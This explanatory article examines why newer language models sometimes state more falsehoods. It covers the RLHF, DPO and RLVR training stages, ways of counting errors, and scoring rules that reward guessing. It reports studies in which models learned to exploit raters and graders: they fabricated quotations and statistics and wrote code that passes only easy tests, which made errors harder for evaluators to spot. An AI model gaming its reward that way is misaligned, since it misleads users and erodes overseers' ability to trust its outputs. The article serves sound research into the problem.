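# Why newer language models sometimes make more factual errors: human ratings, automated rewards and other explanations

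## How language models are rewarded, and how factual errors are counted

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, which their developers replace or update several times a year. New versions are usually better than old ones at mathematics and programming, but some state more falsehoods. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is the best-known case. Such a factuality regression occurs when a model makes more factual errors on a test than its predecessor did, or than it did itself at an earlier stage of training.

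These errors are hallucinations, statements that a model presents as fact although they are false or unsupported by the source it was meant to use. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, distinguish factuality, whether a claim is correct, from source faithfulness, whether the supplied evidence supports it. In tasks such as summarising a document, a true statement can be unfaithful if it comes from elsewhere.

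One possible explanation for why newer language models sometimes make more factual errors is that training on human approval teaches them to write what raters accept without checking. Other possible causes are automated graders, training on other models' outputs, changes in training data, and commercial pressure for longer answers. To tell these explanations apart, readers need to know who or what judges a model's output during training, and how people calculate the error rates they report.

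### The training pipeline

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its parameters to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody judges its output at this stage. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the text provides only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. A large model learns spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows patterns, but a birthday that appears once in the data follows no pattern, and the model tends to give a plausible date instead. When the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

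Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Whoever writes or selects the examples decides what counts as a good answer. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, and the SFT set held about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

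More recently, developers have often trained models on answers written by another, usually larger, model, which is called distillation. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are all public. The "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, learned from about 2.3 million SFT examples, with answers largely from other models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The Olmo team filtered the answers, for instance by running code against test cases and checking that replies obeyed explicit formatting constraints, but none of the filters they list checks the factual claims in an ordinary chat reply.

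Next comes preference training. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and had them rank the answers. They then fitted a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score *r*, so that the scores reproduced the rankings:

P(raters prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

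A gap of one point between two scores thus means a predicted chance of about 73% that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. When goals conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues had the contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. InstructGPT still fabricated less than GPT-3, the model it started from (21% against 41% on tasks where the answer had to stay within the supplied text), though that comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF.

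Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the model being trained can serve as its own reward model. The implied reward of an answer is β · log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when comparing two answers to it. Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. Given pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the method raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, whether people or software chose between them.

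Many training pipelines end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces to the Tülu 3 training recipe. A program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against tests. The model typically writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Olmo 3's mathematics checker returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" gets the same score as a wrong guess.

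Developers vary the order and mix of training methods, and they often change data, rewards and optimization settings together from one release to the next. Yu and colleagues therefore warn that a label such as "SFT+RL" describes a whole training procedure and does not identify which part of it caused a result.

### Human and automated signals

In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste as scored by a learned judge, and RLVR teaches judgment as scored by a program. This is a good first overview, but actual training runs don't divide into human feedback (RLHF and DPO) and automated rewards (RLVR), as it can lead people to assume.

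People ranked answers to train InstructGPT's reward model, a network with six billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored every answer without human review. It matched the choices of contractors outside its training group 69.6% of the time. When a reward model gives a false answer a high score, the cause may be the human rankings or the model's errors in predicting them.

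Often no person compares the answers. For the preference pairs of Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family. The rewards in the stage they call RLVR are only partly verifiable, because about a fifth of the Think model's prompts were general chat. Another language model, Qwen3 32B, graded those replies, sometimes without a reference answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers dropped the conventional reward model. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained grades answers itself, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations. The developers then distilled more than ten specialised teacher models into a single student.

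Human feedback can also come from users. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT to the reward signals for an update of GPT-4o, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and validate their doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the clicks as one likely contributor among several changes, since user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The users had no training or guidelines for rating answers, and many had presumably asked because they didn't know the answer.

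Automated graders also make mistakes. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, rule-based mathematics checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected roughly 7 to 14% of right ones, mostly because of formatting. On one test, a language model used as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. For factual errors, it therefore seems more useful to ask whether the grader had the correct answer to compare against than whether the grader was a person. Contractors who don't look anything up have no such answer, and neither do language models grading open-ended chat.

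### Noise, lean and exploitation

Complaints about "bad ratings" often run together three situations with very different consequences. An invented rater will help to separate them.

Suppose the rater errs at random, approving 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, with nothing about an answer except its truth affecting the odds. A right answer then earns 0.7 more than a wrong one on average. In general the gap is 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the rate of accepting wrong answers and ρ⁻ the rate of rejecting right ones. As long as the gap is above zero, the average reward favours right answers. Training can tolerate a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. The small model Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards, though other models tolerated the noise less well.

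If raters instead approve confident, detailed wrong answers 60% of the time and admissions of ignorance 20% of the time, their errors lean in one direction, and collecting more ratings will not remove them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that independent deviations around a stable preference average out as the data grow, while deviations in a shared direction carry over into the reward model. The paper is about raters under stress, for which it offers a hypothesis but no measurements, but its argument applies to any shared bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two that are relevant to factual errors, a preference for longer answers and a preference for fluent wrong ones. Agreement among raters, which was 72.6% for InstructGPT's contractors, does not protect against such biases, because raters who share a bias agree more often.

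Raters have a lean before anyone trains a model on their judgments. Rater exploitation occurs when a trained model gains approval through errors that raters fail to notice. In the invented case, a model that doesn't know an answer earns three times as much reward by making up details as by admitting ignorance, and reinforcement learning will push it towards making up details if it already does so occasionally. Gupta and Joshi state the same condition for automated graders, calling a grader's error exploitable when the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In one arithmetic experiment they describe, a grader wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A false reward given only half the time had no such effect.

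The idea that models exploit human raters comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which calls this "U-Sophistry", with the U standing for unintended by the developers. The model need not be scheming; Yu and colleagues note that a false answer, even a persistent one, does not establish intent. Establishing exploitation does require showing a change in how accurately people judge answers. The 2024 study compared evaluators' verdicts with known correct answers before and after RLHF. Neither a preference for long answers among raters nor an increase in a model's mistakes is enough to establish exploitation.

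### Three ways to count errors

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. The line between answering and abstaining is somewhat fuzzy. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also counts replies that include caveats or answer only part of a question as abstentions. The language model it uses to identify abstentions was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

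From the three counts, researchers compute three different error measures:

- Share wrong: wrong answers divided by all questions.
- Error rate when answering: wrong answers divided by the questions the model attempted.
- Wrong instead of abstaining: wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly. Some leaderboards call this the hallucination rate.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, models A and B have equal factual knowledge, but B guesses on the questions where A abstains. Model C has far more knowledge than either and almost never abstains.

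| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share wrong | Error rate when answering | Wrong instead of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 17% | 20% |
| B | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40% | 44% | 80% |
| C | 85 | 12 | 3 | 12% | 12% | 80% |

B is worse than A on all three error measures: by 30 percentage points on share wrong, about 28 on error rate when answering, and 60 on wrong instead of abstaining. Their accuracy is the same. If C replaces A, share wrong rises slightly, the error rate when answering falls, and wrong instead of abstaining quadruples, so a headline could fairly report either a regression or an improvement. C's 80% on wrong instead of abstaining is easy to misread, because it covers only the few questions C did not answer correctly, and C gave only 12 false answers in 100.

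On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Ranking by accuracy would put the older model first, but 76% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 54% for the newer model. Of the questions it didn't get right, the older model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 99%, compared with 33% for the newer model.

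### Errors per answer and errors per claim

Errors are simple to count when each question has one short answer. A biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of separate statements, so an evaluator has to choose what to count as a unit. Yu and colleagues give the unit as "atomic claim or answer", where an atomic claim is a single checkable statement. The choice matters a lot when models differ in how much they write. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with 10 claims then has an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and an answer with 40 claims has a 55% chance. Real errors tend to cluster, which reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it.

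If a model writes longer answers but is otherwise unchanged, it will look less reliable when errors are counted per answer, while its error rate per claim stays the same. The rate per claim can even fall if the extra sentences are safe generalities. For example, if an answer with one error in 10 claims is expanded to 40 claims with two errors, its error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but its reader comes away with twice as many false beliefs.

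## What each explanation predicts

Adam Kalai and three co-authors have developed the fullest theory of why language models state falsehoods. They argue that pretraining leaves a model with errors about rare facts, and that later training fails to remove them all because most tests reward guessing. The theory first appeared in September 2025, in the research paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised it for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

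Both parts explain why errors exist. Explaining a factuality regression also requires something that changed between the old model and the new one.

### Errors about rare facts

The argument about pretraining compares two tasks: writing a valid statement, and looking at a statement and judging whether it is valid. For the judging task, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test. It passes a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. They then prove that

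error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how much probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in real text.

The factor of two arises because each falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, while the model writes any falsehood it wrongly passes with a probability above 1/|E|. Wrongly rejected truths also matter, because a calibrated model has to write low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text, and nearly all the low-probability statements available to it are false.

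Birthdays are again the clearest case, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. To estimate how many facts the training text left out, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. For birthdays their bound is

error rate ≥ (share of facts seen exactly once) − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

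where N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once and N is 100 million, the two middle terms subtract about two percentage points, so a well-calibrated base model should get at least 18% wrong. Country capitals appear over and over, and the bound says nothing about them.

The theory doesn't easily explain why models often invent references to books and articles, which usually get mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be poor at storing this kind of information. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, also used an odd definition of truth. According to *Innovation* (2026), it counted anything the source documents could contain as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even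 if it was true. The newer version starts from a set of valid statements and assumes that the training text has no errors. Real text does contain errors, which can only make models hallucinate more.

Post-training can bring the error rate below this floor. OpenAI's paper gives the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as measured by δ.

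The bound therefore predicts regressions in a fairly narrow case, when a new pretraining corpus covers the tested facts less often than the old one did, for instance because the developer replaced web pages with mathematics and code. The rise in errors would already be visible in the base model, before any person or program had graded an answer.

### Graders that pay nothing for "I don't know"

The second part of the theory is about scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. An answer that is right with probability *p* earns *p* points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know".

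Most influential tests work this way. Of the ten that OpenAI's paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also tested a way to reduce errors. They had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also lost accuracy; Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. When the researchers subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the method raised every model's score, including Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would therefore have rejected the version that made fewer errors.

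Kalai and colleagues describe evaluations as contributing to hallucinations indirectly, because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by their scores. OpenAI's summary also says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that reduce hallucination. But RLVR usually uses the 0/1 rule as its reward, so in that case the rule affects the model directly.

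The proposed cure is a penalty for wrong answers, set by a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score for answering by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when *p* exceeds *t*. This threshold is 50% confidence for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. Giving *t* points for "I don't know" and none for errors creates the same incentive, because one scale is a stretched and shifted copy of the other.

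### Raters who miss errors

The same arithmetic extends to people who rate answers. The extension here is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from Kalai and colleagues. Suppose a rater approves every true answer, approves a false one with probability *a*, and gives "I don't know" an average reward of *u*. By answering, the model earns

p + (1 − p)a

which is more than *u* when

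p > (u − a)/(1 − a)

| Judge | Reward for abstaining (*u*) | False answers approved (*a*) | Answering pays when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who catches every error | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Rater who misses 30% of errors | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| The earlier invented rater, who likes a false answer better than none | 0.2 | 0.6 | No minimum: it pays even at *p* = 0 |
| Binary grader with the right answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

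A rater who values honest abstention but misses 30% of errors still encourages a model to answer when it is only 15% confident. With a binary grader, the model is encouraged to answer even at 1% confidence, although the grader never makes a mistake. Both kinds of reward can discourage abstention, so a model that has started to guess more could have learned to do so from either.

A binary grader and a human rater create different incentives when the model has no chance of being right, as with a question that has no answer. A perfect binary grader gives no reward for fabricating an answer or for abstaining, so the model has no reason to prefer either. A rater with *a* above *u* rewards the fabrication.

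They also differ in how the model can raise its reward. With a rater who misses errors, the model can either be right more often (raising *p*) or be wrong more convincingly (raising *a*). Each extra point of *p* adds (1 − a) points of reward, and each extra point of *a* adds (1 − p). So whenever *p* is smaller than *a*, becoming more convincing raises the reward more than an equal gain in accuracy. At *p* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.3, raising *p* by ten points adds 0.07 to the average reward, while raising *a* by ten points adds 0.08. Becoming more convincing may well be easier, too, since the model can change its tone without learning any facts. If the model is exploiting raters, approval should therefore rise while accuracy does not. With a grader that compares the final answer with a correct reference, the model can raise its reward only by being right more often.

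Language models used as judges can have a high *a* too. WildBench is the only one of the ten tests in OpenAI's paper that could give some credit for uncertainty. It uses a language model to score replies from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user scores 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply that may contain hallucinations scores 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore easily score below an invented answer.

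### Do outcome rewards raise errors or only slow learning?

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) reports that reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary ones in its measurements. It offers three theorems, using the same 0/1 reward, to explain why, but it is doubtful that they explain a rise in errors.

Li and Ng's first theorem is about noise. Training uses sampled answers to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. In the simplest algorithm, a wrong answer contributes nothing and a right one contributes a vector *g*. If a fraction *p* of answers are right, the average contribution is *pg* and the variance of each contribution is p(1 − p)‖g‖². When *p* is small, the noise is large relative to the signal, as Li and Ng write in their proof. The standard deviation divided by the mean is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 at *p* = 0.5 and about 10 at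 *p* = 0.01. They also state that the variance itself is extremely high when *p* is small, but it is low, because the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 to about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01.

Such noise makes learning slow and erratic. Li and Ng sample eight answers to each prompt, and at *p* = 0.01 about 92% of these groups would contain no right answer, so the model would learn nothing about correctness from them. But the noise doesn't push the model towards false answers, so its accuracy should stay roughly the same rather than get worse.

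According to the second theorem, the policy (the model's distribution over possible answers) must keep its entropy, or randomness, above some minimum, and this randomness raises the risk of hallucination. The proof assumes that every unexplored answer keeps a probability of at least ε. This is a sensible condition for successful exploration, but it does not follow from the reward, because a model that always gives the right answer earns the maximum reward with no randomness. A base model is also already random, so keeping some of that randomness would not make it less accurate than before. The randomness would have to increase to do that, and the theorem does not show that it does.

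In the third theorem, a model that always gives the same wrong answer earns zero reward and receives a zero gradient, so training never changes it. This is correct and may explain why some confident errors survive, but it does not explain how the model became confident in them. The same proof would apply to a model that always said "I don't know", which also earns zero reward and receives a zero gradient, so the theorem gives no reason to expect false answers rather than abstentions.

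The prediction is clearer for whether a model answers or abstains. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) compares the two for mathematics problems under a limit on output length, where a model can fail by submitting a wrong answer or no answer. When the reward is 0 or 1 and is compared with the group's average, as is usual, training discourages wrong and missing answers equally on average and encourages right ones. Reinforcing right answers also strengthens the habit of answering, even though training doesn't favour wrong answers over missing ones.

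Chen and Li then use a simplified model to track how often a system attempts an answer during training and how often its attempts succeed. Under the 0/1 reward, any system that starts with some attempts and some successes ends up always attempting and always succeeding. The perfect success rate depends on success improving with practice, which is a reasonable assumption for mathematics. But practice cannot recover a birthday that was missing from the training text. If the habit of answering carries over to such questions, the system attempts more of them at the same success rate and makes more errors.

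Automated rewards should lead to more factual errors if the earlier model abstained on some questions and the habit of answering, learned on answerable questions, spreads to unanswerable ones. They should not add errors in this way if the earlier model already answered every question, because it had no abstentions that could become wrong answers.

Penalties for wrong answers should reverse the effect, but the outcome of training also depends on where the model starts. For a penalty λ, Chen and Li's break-even success rate is λ/(1 + λ), the same threshold as in Kalai and colleagues' rule. A model below this rate can stop answering before it becomes good enough to benefit from trying. In one worked case with a penalty of 1, a model that initially succeeds on 20% of its attempts recovers only if it starts out attempting more than 36% of problems. If it starts at 25%, it eventually stops attempting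 any, and its success rate stalls at about 31%. Training experiments have met the same difficulty. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed reward for abstaining could trap a model in abstention, while 0/1 rewards removed abstention entirely. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns more generally that even if a rule for penalising errors is optimal on paper, the training algorithm may be unable to reach the behaviour it rewards. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derive a related payoff inequality in which the success rate changes during training.

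Two experiments show that changing the reward can work, but that behaviour follows the threshold only loosely. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" cut one small model's wrong answers to medical multiple-choice questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. The same reward made another small model abstain on every question. On open-ended questions the method failed, mainly because the starting model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an open admission of uncertainty and 0 for an error. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions in one factual test and 27.5% in another, although it could have received full reward by abstaining every time. It apparently kept its confident answers because doing so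 required the smallest change in behaviour.

### Five explanations as tests

With these payoffs worked out, human approval and automated graders make fairly specific predictions. The other three explanations need less mathematics.

Distillation should raise errors when the teacher model knows much more than the student, because the student learns to write detailed answers about facts it never acquired. Errors should rise during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. Changes to the pretraining data should make the base model less accurate, mostly on rare facts in subjects that the new data covers less.

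Commercial pressure for longer answers is a motive that can affect a model only through some training method or instruction. A developer might train on users' clicks, tell raters to value thoroughness, or write an instruction that asks for detail. The distinctive prediction of this explanation is that longer answers will contain more false claims, while the error rate per claim stays about the same.

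In the table, matching letters mark predictions that two or more explanations share.

| Explanation | Models that should get worse | Tasks affected | Stage where errors rise | What else should appear | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Those trained on ratings from people who do not look answers up | Questions whose answers are hard for a reader to check | RLHF or DPO | Approval rises while accuracy does not; people accept more false answers; fewer abstentions (A); more false claims per answer (B) | Raters who have the correct answers; more reward for abstaining |
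| Automated graders | Those given much RLVR, if the earlier model often abstained | Hard or unanswerable factual questions | RLVR | Fewer abstentions (A); accuracy steady or slightly higher; people spot errors as well as before | Reward for abstaining, or a penalty for errors |
| Distillation | Small students of much larger teachers | Rare facts (C) that the teacher knows and the student does not | SFT | Fewer abstentions (A); the teacher's level of detail without its accuracy | Removing answers that go beyond the student's knowledge |
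| Changed training data | Those whose new pretraining text covers fewer of the tested facts | Rare facts (C) in the subjects that lost coverage | Pretraining | Lower accuracy even when the model must answer; common facts unaffected | Restoring the missing text |
| Commercial pressure for longer answers | Chat products tuned or instructed to give more detail | Open-ended requests, but not one-line answers | Any stage that affects length, or an instruction added after training | More false claims per answer (B); steady error rate per claim | A limit on length |

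A fall in abstentions (A) is the easiest sign to observe but the least informative, because three explanations predict it. Saved checkpoints can help narrow down the explanations by showing whether the fall came during SFT, preference training or RLVR. This works less well when a developer mixes methods within a stage, as in the last stage of Olmo 3's training. When a grader has no correct answer to compare against, the human-approval row is the better guide to what will happen, even if no human is involved. In that case, though, the model will exploit the grader's blind spots and may not fool people.

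Accuracy helps distinguish missing knowledge from a greater willingness to guess. If automated rewards have only made a model guess more, it should give about as many right answers as its cautious predecessor and many more wrong ones, like model B in the earlier hypothetical test. If the pretraining data lost some facts, it should also give fewer right answers. Forcing both models to answer every question removes most of the difference in willingness and leaves the difference in knowledge. Running the same check on the base models helps test the rare-facts explanation (C), since distillation cannot affect a base model that has not yet learned from a teacher.

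The overlap in false claims per answer (B) requires a control for length. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used one. Post-trained models fabricated many more references when a prompt asked for citations, but this might have been because they wrote more. Naboulsi therefore added a prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations. The request for citations raised fabrication by 28.4 percentage points more than the request for length did (12.6 points in the analysis as originally registered), so length alone was not the cause.

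Naboulsi also tried to separate inability from incentive. Some of the 900 questions had obscure but real sources, and others had no source. Naboulsi reasoned that a model unable to recall a reference would behave the same way on both kinds of question, while a model trained towards fabrication would not, because an honest answer looks different in the two cases. Post-training raised fabrication overall from 4.8% to 56.7%, but the increase was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted. Based on the rater arithmetic, this null result seems to be weak evidence against an effect of rewards. A rater who checks nothing would approve an invented reference equally often in both cases, so the incentives differ only if the rater values the two honest replies differently. Naboulsi answers the title question "possibly, but not proven", because the study did not change any reward during training.

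Yu and colleagues describe an experiment that would do so. Researchers would start from one base checkpoint, assign different rewards at random, keep the data, budget, optimisation and evaluation the same, and repeat the training with several random seeds. To show a trade-off between reasoning and factual reliability, they also require that a single change improve reasoning and reduce factual reliability, each by a margin chosen in advance. None of the 58 sources they checked met this standard. Showing a factuality regression requires only the drop in factual reliability, so smaller experiments can still test particular rows of the table.

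## Training experiments that reward human approval

The most direct way to test the human-approval explanation is to train a model on approval and measure its truthfulness before and after. Two OpenAI models showed the first signs of the effect before anyone had designed an experiment to look for it.

### Early signs in InstructGPT and GPT-4

On tasks tied to a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information less often than GPT-3 but more often than the SFT model, the intermediate version trained to imitate human demonstrations. In the charts published with OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the rates were 41% for GPT-3, about 8% for the SFT model and about 17% for InstructGPT (21% in the text of the accompanying paper). Imitating demonstrations had therefore removed most of the fabrication, and RLHF brought some of it back. The contractors still preferred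 InstructGPT's answers overall.

This drop in factual accuracy between two stages of training appeared at the stage where the human-approval explanation predicts it. It is weaker evidence that the model was exploiting its raters. The contractors had the source text in front of them, so they could have caught the invented details, and during training they were told to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness. They also labeled each output as simply containing a hallucination or not, so longer answers would have raised the rate even with no change in errors per claim. On TruthfulQA, however, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues found most of their RLHF models slightly more truthful than GPT-3.

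A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for the pretrained model and 7.4 points after post-training. GPT-4's post-training included more than RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show which step caused the change. Worse calibration also doesn't imply more errors, because a model can become overconfident while still getting as many questions right.

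### Approval rises, correctness does not

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the best-known experiment on the subject, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to detect. They chose two tasks that had known correct answers but were hard for people to check quickly.

In the question-answering task, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In the programming task, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all the hidden tests (34 on average). Wen and colleagues started with models of about seven billion parameters each, already trained on example solutions, and trained them further with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

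The experiments used three rewards. For question answering, one reward model was trained to imitate people's judgments of arguments in the same task, and another was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers to any prompt they like. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests.

To measure the effect on people, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

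| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the question task, random guessing would give evaluators an error rate of 50%, so they did worse than chance once the model had been trained with the task-specific reward. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise cannot be explained by the model failing different questions. In terms of the earlier rater arithmetic, *a* rose by roughly 18 to 24 percentage points while *p* stayed about the same.

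Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors when judging the model's outputs after RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced this result alone. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models again with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose far less. On the question task, many evaluators chose "unsure" because this reward did not encourage good explanations. The comparison supports the view that the flawed reward caused the problem, since reinforcement learning with the correct reward had a smaller effect.

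The experiment shows that the model learned to exploit its raters. Its errors became harder to spot, but it was wrong about as often as before, so the experiment does not show that training made it less factual. The model also had to choose an answer every time, so the experiment could not detect whether it had become less likely to decline to answer.

### How the errors became convincing

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. The earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, but the later ones were more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model also quoted real but misleading fragments of the passage. Its arguments became more consistent, while the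 earlier version might switch from defending one answer to defending the other.

After RLHF, the model's incorrect programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests and still fail most of the hidden ones, whereas incorrect programs written before RLHF typically failed the first test the evaluator tried. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to check by reading. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the hidden tests, and rejected the starting model's, which passed 58.3%.

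Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem by adapting a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF model.

### A disputed replication

This setup partly resembles commercial training. The Chatbot Arena ratings came from real users, the training algorithm was common, and nobody prompted the model to deceive or trained it on examples of deception. But the models were small and each was trained on a single task, whereas a commercial assistant is trained on a very wide mixture of tasks.

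The programming reward came from two easy tests, not from people. Wen and colleagues chose these tests because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests, writing 2.4 per program on average. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The reward therefore approximates a hurried programmer's judgment fairly well, but it is also a weak automated grader. The earlier prediction that people would spot errors as well as before under automated rewards assumed a grader with the correct answer. A grader that checks only easy cases can evidently teach a model to make errors that people also miss.

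The question-answering task has a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original code and found that the training program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and in 86 to 88% of cases it judged that the shortened one did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. In most cases, then, neither the model being trained nor the reward model had enough information to identify the right answer. In the reruns, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

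The researchers then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passage available to both the model and its judge. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, that could read longer texts. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it ended at about 50% in the original experiment.

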